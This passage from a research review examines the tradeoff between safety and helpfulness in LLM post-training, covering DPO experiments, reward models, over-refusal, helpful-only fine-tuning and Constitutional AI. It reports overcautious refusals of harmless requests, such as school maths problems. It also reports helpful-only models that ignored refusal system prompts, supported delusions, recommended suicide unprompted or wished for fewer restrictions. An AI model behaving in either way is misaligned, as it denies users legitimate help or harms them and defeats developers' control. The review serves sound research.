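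Giving full helpfulness marks for a guessed dose seems odd if helpfulness means doing what a user legitimately wants. Under ToolEmu's original instructions, helpfulness essentially meant completing the task safely, so Plaut deleted every mention of safety from them to measure safety and helpfulness separately. The two scores then had almost no linear relationship in the training data. A straight-line fit to one score explained 1% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.01).

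To build that data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and paired runs of the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on these pairs. Some versions were trained on safety alone, some on helpfulness alone, some on one after the other, and some on the average of the two scores. Each version was trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, using a different evaluator from the one that scored its training data.

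Plaut expected the four models to start out safe and to lose safety under helpfulness training, as earlier studies of chat models had found. But although their developers had already trained them for safety, the models tended to act at the first opportunity and scored poorly from the start. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and for helpfulness second, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

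$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ is training on safety alone, $H$ is training on helpfulness alone, and $S,H$ is safety followed by helpfulness. A value of 0 means helpfulness training erased the whole safety gain, and 1 means it erased none. Persistence averaged 0.84. When the order was reversed, safety training erased nearly all of the helpfulness gain, and persistence averaged 0.11 or 0.04, depending on a training setting.

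This result suggests that late safety training isn't always fragile. But Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would also have left safety intact.

Across all the trained models, larger gains in safety over the starting point usually came with larger losses in helpfulness, and a straight line fitted the changes with an R² of 0.77. Training on both goals at once gave only another point on that line, even though the data contained runs that scored well on both.

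Plaut leaves open whether the cause is a general limitation of DPO, too little data, a fundamental interaction between safety and helpfulness, or something else. Too little data is plausible because the combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while every single-goal dataset had more than 10,000. Plaut partly compensated by training on the combined pairs for three passes instead of one.

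The rule for choosing the combined pairs may also have contributed. The two runs' average scores had to differ by at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the rejected run could average no more than 1. A reckless success, with 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, averages 1.5 or 2. A flat refusal averages 1.5. Neither could be the rejected run, so no pair trained a model to prefer a safe and helpful run to a reckless success or a flat refusal.

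The experiment is also relevant to the content version of the artifact claim, that the tradeoff comes from teaching safety as refusal. A tradeoff appeared even though few of these tasks call for a refusal. However, a flat refusal receives the full safety score, so the safety training may still have taught some refusal.

### Conflict inside reward models

In RLHF, the two goals can conflict before RL training of the assistant begins, because a reward model first has to learn from both kinds of comparison. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, based on three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. The table shows how often the models preferred the right answer in some of the tests.

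| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard set) | 96% | 16% | 94% |
| Dangerous requests that call for refusal | 0.2% | 96% | 42% |
| XSTest prompts that call for refusal | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| XSTest prompts that call for an answer | 91% | 6% | 64% |

The mixed models often did worse than models trained only on the relevant goal, and Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the goals interfere with each other. But the single-goal models are a questionable standard. On XSTest, those trained on harmlessness preferred a refusal for almost every prompt, safe or unsafe, and those trained on helpfulness almost always preferred an answer. Averaged over the two kinds of prompt, each got about half right, which is no better than chance. The mixed models preferred refusals to unsafe prompts less consistently than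 the harmlessness models, and answers to safe prompts less consistently than the helpfulness models, but they were much better at telling the two kinds apart and got 75% right.

On some tests of helpfulness, the models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness. The adversarial sets of LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, penalise answers that only seem helpful. Across four of these sets, the harmlessness-trained models were right 64% to 74% of the time, and the helpfulness-trained models were right 21% to 41% of the time. The harmlessness-trained models also did slightly better on factuality and precise instruction-following, though both groups did badly on these.

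Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers. A simpler explanation is that it makes them generally prefer answers that look less helpful. That preference would help them on tests where the more attractive answer is wrong, and it would also explain why they preferred the worse answer more than 80% of the time on ordinary instructions.

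The researchers then found the neurons most active on each goal and switched them off. Without their harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness-trained models lost about 12 percentage points on harmlessness tests and gained slightly on helpfulness tests. Without their helpfulness neurons, the helpfulness-trained models lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. The researchers infer that each set of neurons suppresses performance on the other goal. But switching neurons off also pushed the reward scores towards zero. A model that nearly always picks the wrong answer on a test will improve if its choices become more random, so the gains are weak evidence that the neurons suppress performance.

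The neurons important to both goals provide better evidence of conflict. Models trained only for harmlessness and models trained only for helpfulness shared about half of their important neurons, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by little more than a point at most.

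Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-goal model into the mixed one. They scored the result +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with about +0.4 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the average was close to zero. The goals therefore seem to compete for some of the same neurons in these small models, mainly when the models judge harm. This may be less of a problem in larger models, since Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled mixed data better.

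### What the labels reward

All 54 reward models were trained on the same human judgements, so flaws in those judgements might explain part of the apparent conflict between goals. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, because the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. Training on these judgements therefore rewards useless answers and some harmful ones along with good refusals.

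Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models on the data with DPO. They chose models without extensive safety training so that any new caution would come from the dataset. After training on the helpfulness comparisons alone, the models refused about 0.1% of XSTest's safe prompts and no more than 1.4% of the unsafe ones. After training on the full dataset, they refused 16% to 34% of the safe prompts and 44% to 63% of the unsafe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs, up from 0.1%, and some of these replies apologised for not understanding the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their figures may count some confused replies as refusals.

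GPT-2 also refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 30% of those that mentioned young people. The researchers suspected that models were learning to associate some groups with harm, so they removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. GPT-2's refusal rate then fell from 34% to 23% on safe XSTest prompts and from 61% to 49% on unsafe ones. These rates correspond to a discrimination ($d'$) of about 0.7 both before and after filtering, so filtering made the model less cautious without making it better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones.

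Chehbouni and colleagues think safety and usefulness seem to conflict mainly because developers leave ethical questions until the final stages of development. This is close to the timing version of the artifact claim. But their experiments varied the data and not the stage of training, so they are evidence about bad labels rather than timing.

Even with better labels, labelers would still have to settle conflicts between values. UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, originally rated answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A version common in DPO training reduces these ratings to a single label marking one answer in each pair as better. *Helpful or Safe?* describes a test in which three automatic scorers judged 500 random pairs again. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a safety scorer agreed only 45.2% of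 the time, slightly below chance ($p = 0.033$).

The safety scorer and one of the general-purpose scorers are parts of the same reward model, so the gap between them doesn't come from using different models. The gap isn't very surprising, because none of the four original ratings measured safety. With agreement this close to 50%, the verdicts contain little information about safety, though they lean slightly against it. A developer who trains on them is mostly teaching helpfulness.

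Preference training can undo some earlier safety training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks the open model Olmo through post-training. Two rounds of fine-tuning on example answers made the model safer, and preference training with DPO then made it less safe.

### Training for helpfulness alone

If harmlessness only reduced helpfulness, removing it should make an assistant more useful. Developers train "helpful-only" models to comply with every request, partly to test dangerous abilities without refusals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, examined three such versions of Claude and two models based on Qwen.

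These models had changed in other ways too. Most still helped with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, which makes them less useful to a developer who wants to control what they refuse. Most also supported users' delusions. Some complied with a harmful request and then expressed regret when the user asked about it. One Claude version, however, still refused many harmful requests.

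Jinx, a modified Qwen model, was the worst of the five. It often suggested dangerous or criminal actions in reply to questions that didn't ask for them. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour much more widely. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 showed it more rarely, usually in answers that expressed a wish for fewer restrictions.

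*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject, and that fine-tuning on harmless human data made this worse. In another experiment, OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code, and the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version of the model.

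To look for the cause of these faults, the helpful-only study trained three models to comply with harmful requests, adding maths problems to preserve general ability. These models showed many of the same faults. When harmless examples replaced the harmful ones in the fine-tuning stage, the models complied with few harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment.

The researchers then added questions and answers about a written description of a helpful-only character. The models still complied with harmful requests, but they showed less misalignment, expressed less regret, and were better at following a system prompt that told them to refuse. They continued to support delusions. Much of the damage therefore came from training compliance without teaching a coherent character. This somewhat supports the content version of the artifact claim, since changing what post-training taught reduced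 the side effects without moving the training to an earlier stage.

The study also found that safety training isn't the only source of refusals. The researchers fine-tuned several base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, on only harmless maths conversations, and some of them still often refused harmful requests.

### A safety tax on reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, gave researchers a new way to test for an alignment tax on general ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples. They compared DirectRefusal, a dataset that gives a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal, with SafeChain, which contains long chains of thought.

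| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also improved safety less. The researchers concluded that the tradeoff seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way.

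But some of the loss came with no gain in safety. Training on SafeChain lowered another model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, by 8 points, while the share of the model's answers that were harmful rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 fell by only 1 point. SafeChain's answers had also come from a DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model itself would write.

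Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on a 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal reduced its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the safety examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and its average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Rewriting the data therefore avoided about three-quarters of the accuracy loss, though the model was slightly less safe.

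Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, changed the training method instead of the data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. Full fine-tuning alters the weights in many directions, although a few may be enough to make a model refuse. In LoRA's simplest form, the correction to each weight matrix is one column multiplied by one row. On three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this form made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level.

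Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA was not effective on an ordinary instruction-following model. Plaut also trained agents with LoRA and still found a tradeoff, so small updates don't always prevent one.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported a reinforcement learning method that removes the part of each safety update that would harm reasoning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 52% to 99%, while average accuracy on tests of maths, coding and knowledge hardly changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%. But over-refusal rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. A second version, trained partly on harmless requests that looked harmful, had an over-refusal rate of 22.3% and gave safe responses to 96% of harmful prompts.

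The first version lost almost none of its reasoning ability, but both versions became more cautious and less useful for harmless requests that look harmful. Both also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which moved the frontier outward. If every safe response counts as a refusal, $d'$ rose from roughly 1.7 to 2.4 in the first version and 2.5 in the second.

Later work thus confirms the loss that Huang and colleagues measured, but does not show that it is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) still defines the safety tax as a loss of performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause, and notes that even methods that reduce it leave a slight loss. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

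### Other models on the same tasks

The line through Plaut's trained models doesn't rule out a better result, and neither does the correlation that Cui and colleagues found. A single model above the line is enough to show that a better result is possible.

In Plaut's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 2.58 for helpfulness and 2.45 for safety across the two evaluators. Phi 4, the best of the four models before Plaut trained them, averaged 2.43 and 1.51. An agent therefore doesn't have to give up as much helpfulness for safety on the ToolEmu tasks as Plaut's trained models did.

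GPT-5 is more capable and was trained differently, and either difference could explain its lead. Most of the experiments that found a tradeoff used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the reward models and the models in the dataset audit were even smaller. A small model may not be able to tell which files are safe to delete, so the best it can do is ask or refuse.

None of these experiments compared early and late safety training either. They show that common methods and flawed data can produce a tradeoff in post-training, but they can't show whether teaching the same behavior during pretraining would have reduced helpfulness less.

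## Why trained refusals spread to harmless requests

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even if every refusal in its training data responds to a harmful request. Suppose a developer trains it to reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when someone asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of that reply, then adjusts all the parameters to make the reply more likely.

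When a model is trained to refuse a request to steal documents from a filing cabinet, nothing in the example marks "steal" as the reason for the refusal. "Filing cabinet" and "documents" come before the same reply, so the update can link them to refusal too. The model uses the same parameters for every request, so the update also affects its reply to someone who has lost the key to their own cabinet. A training example that answers a harmless question about filing cabinets would counter this effect, but a general collection of instructions may not contain one.

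### How far an update spreads

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe this spread with a formula from the study of learning dynamics, which tracks how training on one example changes a model's output on another. If a model trains on refusing a request $x$, the probability that it refuses another request $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity term $K$:

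$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Two requests are similar in this sense if the same parameters influence the replies to both. Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising the first slightly increases the chance of refusing "How do I kill a person?" by 3 units and "How do I kill a Python process?" by 2, but has no effect on a question about hurricanes. Raising the second slightly increases the chance of refusing each of the three by 1. Multiplying the first request's effects by those of another request, parameter by parameter, and adding the products gives $K = 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 7$ for the Python question and $K = 3 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$ for the hurricane question. Training the model to refuse the first request therefore makes it more likely to refuse both of the others, but the effect on the Python question is seven times as large.

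Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. The similarity between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes stayed high and roughly constant throughout training, and refusals of both rose together. For part of training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The similarity figures come from only 25 prompts of each kind, and they measure how strongly two prompts are linked, not whether an update makes the model more likely to refuse both.

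The proposed remedy is an extra training stage, before safety training, that makes each model's internal representations of 500 toxic prompts less similar to those of XSTest's 250 safe ones. Since this stage used XSTest's prompts, OR-Bench is a fairer test. The share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that the models answered rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen 7B, from 59% to 85% for Llama and from 72% to 83% for the smallest model. The share of toxic prompts that got safe responses fell by one or two percentage points in the two larger models and rose by nine in the smallest. Llama also lost some general ability, including five or six points on two science tests.

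Simply adding XSTest's safe prompts, with answers, to the fine-tuning data helped less. Qwen 7B then answered 53% of the OR-Bench prompts, and Llama didn't improve.

### The harmless part of a harmful request

If harmless details in training requests become linked to refusal, a request that contains only those details should also be refused. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harmful intent but keep the harmless events. The filing cabinet request became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally and securely. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the rewritten request, they tried again. They call the rewritten requests refusal triggers.

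An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused 4% of these triggers before safety training and 71% after training on a mixture of refusals and harmless examples. The researchers then rewrote the triggers to be less and less like the originals. The refusal rate stayed at 71% when only the wording changed, but fell to 64% when the rewrite could drop one detail and to 45% when it could drop several.

Xue and colleagues also examined the internal states of a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals. They compared its states for harmless questions from Koala, a collection of everyday dialogue, with its states for the most similar triggers. The questions the model rejected were closer to the triggers than the questions it answered. This fits the account but is weaker evidence than the rewording experiment, because the comparison used the last token of each request in the model's later layers, where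 the state may already reflect the coming reply. A rejected question could therefore resemble a trigger because the model is about to refuse both.

The remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use them as harmless training examples. For the uncensored Llama model, the table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca.

| Measure | Before safety training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus answered triggers |
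|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The triggers greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. With reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, safety fell further. Refusals of the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 98% to 57%, but the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered rose from 8% to 25%.

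The comparison probably makes the remedy look more effective than it is, because it starts from a model that refuses an unusually high 96% of school maths problems. Lu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B mostly on Alpaca, and their version still answered most OR-Bench prompts. Even with the triggers, over-refusal remained well above its level before safety training.

The harmless examples also had to closely resemble the harmful ones. When the researchers trained on the reworded triggers that had lost details, refusals of Koala questions rose from 21% to 55% or 60%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8% to about 4%.

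### The same opening every time

Both the requests and the replies in safety data can cause over-refusal. A typical reply has a stock refusal sentence followed by reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated these two parts. They fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

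| Reply to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 60% | 2% | 4% |
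| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Deleting the refusal sentence nearly doubled the share of safe prompts the model answered. The model still declined most harmful requests, for example by explaining that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous. If every failure to comply counts as a refusal, $d'$, which measures how well the model separates harmful prompts from safe ones, rose from about 1.8 to between 2.1 and 2.6, depending on the harmful test. The model could therefore be more helpful at the same level of harmlessness.

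The results for Mistral 7B were similar. It answered 75% of the safe prompts, up from 49%, but also answered 6% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, up from none. Removing the sentence barely changed either model's average safety on four tests that include attempts to get round safety training. General ability also stayed about the same.

The most informative row in the table is "Thank you for asking!", because it isn't a refusal but did nearly as much damage as an apology. This suggests that much of the problem comes from using a fixed opening, whatever its wording. When replies to harmful requests all begin the same way, the model can learn to produce that beginning whenever a request contains a risky word, regardless of what the user wants.

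Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal sentence only to replies to requests that contained one chosen word. The model then answered fewer harmless requests containing that word. The share it answered fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 80% to 70% for "drug". The largest drop was for "money", from 60% to 36%, but it is less convincing because the share also fell to 42% when they tied the refusal sentence to any of the other four words.

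The pattern also appeared without fine-tuning. Base Llama 3.1 8B answered 52% of the safe prompts when the sample replies in its prompt included both refusal sentences and reasons, and 81% when they gave only reasons. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so changes to them can't explain the difference.

### Why refusals outweigh answers

Uniform refusals may also have an outsized effect on training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined the parameter updates that different examples produce in Llama 2 7B Chat. Updates from harmful requests paired with refusals were very similar to one another, while updates from harmless examples varied much more. Similar updates have a larger combined effect because they cancel less when summed. If 200 updates of equal size all point the same way, their sum is 200 times the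 size of one update, but if they point in random directions, it is only about 14 times the size.

The updates from harmful examples were also closer to those that would teach the model to refuse a harmless look-alike than to those that would teach it to answer. Training can therefore make the model more likely to refuse look-alikes even when the labels are correct. This resembles the conflict over shared neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova found in reward models.

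Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal states in two dimensions. Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes formed distinct groups at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. The researchers suggest that the model partly loses the distinction in those later layers. But some of the overlap may come from compressing thousands of dimensions into two.

The paper's method, GOAL, addresses both problems. When the model is trained to answer a look-alike, GOAL removes the part of the update that lies along the main directions of the refusal updates. It also trains the model to separate its final-layer representations of harmful requests and look-alikes. The training data consisted of 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes with helpful answers.

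| Model | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered before | After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | After GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 20% | 59% | 73% |
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 58% | 70% |

The loss of safety was small. Across four safety tests, Llama 2 7B's share of safe responses fell from 99.8% to 98.6%, while the 13B model's share didn't change and Gemma's rose slightly. For the two Llama models, most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on the examples, without GOAL's changes to the updates. Some of the look-alikes used in training came from OR-Bench, though the test used different prompts. On CoCoNot, which supplied no training data, GOAL beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 2 points for Llama 2 7B.

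### Two findings from 2024

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Because even a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, safety training can produce refusals by teaching only the opening.

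Qi and colleagues explained why training rarely corrects this. People don't normally write example responses that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalised for what it would write after one.

Later methods affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into a harmful answer, the model's internal signs of recognising harm are clearer at later points in the answer.

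The depth of safety training seems to be a separate issue from over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 with a method based on Qi and colleagues' proposal, in which the refusal comes after the start of a compliant reply. With Alpaca as the harmless data, refusals of the hard OR-Bench prompts still rose from 5% to almost 100%. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that spreads safety more widely across a model. With that method, over-refusal rose slightly in one small Gemma model and stayed the same or fell slightly in the others.

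*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction in the internal activations of each of 13 open chat models that controlled refusal. Strengthening it made the models refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

A single direction now seems too simple an explanation of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including safety refusals, requests for missing information and over-refusals. Many of the directions were clearly distinct, but in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, strengthening any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Strengthening them therefore made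 the models more cautious without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Recognising harm and refusing it are also separable. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. A simple classifier fitted to each original model's internal states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly at the end of the request in every version, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the reply began, however, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests.

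Harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing, rather than the recognition itself. This is only weak evidence that models over-refuse despite recognising that a request is harmless, because Cao and colleagues used ordinary harmless requests, not look-alikes such as requests to kill a Python process. Look-alikes are harder to tell apart from harmful requests, and Lu and colleagues report that classifiers based on internal states still perform poorly on them.

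### Refusals before safety training

Base models can refuse harmful requests without any fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests, while two post-trained versions refused 98% and 99%. Three other base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, refused 48% on average.

Some researchers doubt that these are pure base models. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate some of Qwen2's pretraining data and added instruction examples, and it may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Web text collected after ChatGPT's release can also contain chatbot refusals.

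LLaMA 1's refusals are harder to explain this way, because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, though often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Pythia 12B, whose training corpus is public, refused 13%. Contaminated data probably makes base models refuse more often and more like chatbots, but it doesn't seem to account for every refusal. Ordinary web text includes many examples of people saying they can't help, so a model predicting an assistant's reply to a criminal request may predict a refusal.

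Post-training still changes how refusal works. The official chat version of Llama 3.1 refused all 100 harmless test requests when its own refusal direction was added, but only 8% when the base model's direction was added. Another post-trained version refused 85% with the base model's direction, so how well that direction carries over depends on the post-training.

### Effects beyond the assistant's replies

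Post-training can also affect much more than the opening of a reply. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to predict what the user will write next. A neutral predictor would give each task an even chance. Nguyen used 100 pairs of tasks and varied their order and which side of the coin went with each.

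Base models from three families gave the harmless task close to half the probability. Most of the post-trained versions gave it more than half, and the effect generally grew with model size. Qwen 2.5 14B gave it about 83%, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. Standard post-training teaches a model to produce the assistant's words, not the user's, so its effects had spread beyond the text the model was directly trained to produce.

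Olmo's developers release checkpoints from each training stage, which makes it possible to see when the bias appears. In the 32B chat model, it first appeared during DPO. The reasoning version also went through DPO but never developed the bias. The chat model's preference data compared assistant replies, while the reasoning model's compared the quality of reasoning, so the content of the data may have mattered more than the training method.

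Nguyen's result is evidence that post-training isn't purely shallow, but the bias could still come from late training, since it was small or absent in base models. Nguyen also didn't measure refusals, so the result can't show that the same change causes over-refusal.

### Why the content matters more than the timing

All four remedies reduced over-refusal without moving refusal training to an earlier stage, which supports the content version of the artifact claim, but in a narrower form. The models still learned to decline harmful requests, and they over-refused less when the replies were less uniform or when training taught them to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones. A developer who replaced every refusal with the same polite alternative might run into the same problem.

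Some indirect evidence supports the view that the tradeoff is a product of late training. Lu and colleagues trace the similarity between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes to pretraining, so the model already links them when post-training begins. If pretraining separated the two more clearly, later refusals could spread less to harmless requests.

Moving the refusals themselves into pretraining is less promising, because the similarity formula applies to an update at any stage. Maini and colleagues turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why, and used them to pretrain a model called SafeLM. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate", and refused to design a diaper advertisement because the product was for children. These two examples show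 that teaching refusals early doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal, though they don't show how often it happens.

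## Post-training methods that gain on both measures

Several post-training methods have improved both safety and usefulness, although changing only post-training should do little for either if the tradeoff arises because safety training comes too late. The best-known of these methods come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly tested their own methods.

### Explaining objections instead of evading

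Anthropic's early assistants often refused to discuss controversial questions, and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation once a user had asked something objectionable. *Constitutional AI* traces this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Its method replaces the crowdworkers' judgements of harm with a model's.

In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The researchers then ask it to say what is harmful about its answer and rewrite it. The new version explains that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

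In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model picks the less harmful one, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning.

In crowdworkers' comparisons, the resulting assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and they were almost never evasive. Some tradeoff remained, because having the judging model reason step by step about harm made the assistant slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful.

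The comparison probably favoured the new method. The researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but the crowdworkers whose judgements trained the older assistants had no such instruction. Part of the gain therefore comes from a new standard for what makes a good refusal. The result still supports the content version of the artifact claim, because training on the old standard had made the assistants evasive.

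Too much of the new training made the assistants harsh with some users, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Teaching the rules themselves

In Constitutional AI, written principles determine which answers the model learns to prefer, but the model doesn't learn the principles themselves. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety rules so that it can apply them in its chain of thought before answering. OpenAI used this method for its reasoning models, including o1 and o3.

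OpenAI first trains the model for helpfulness, with no safety data. It then gives the model safety-related requests with the relevant rules in the system prompt, and the model reasons about those rules before it replies. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and replies, which teaches it to recall the rules when they aren't in the prompt. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

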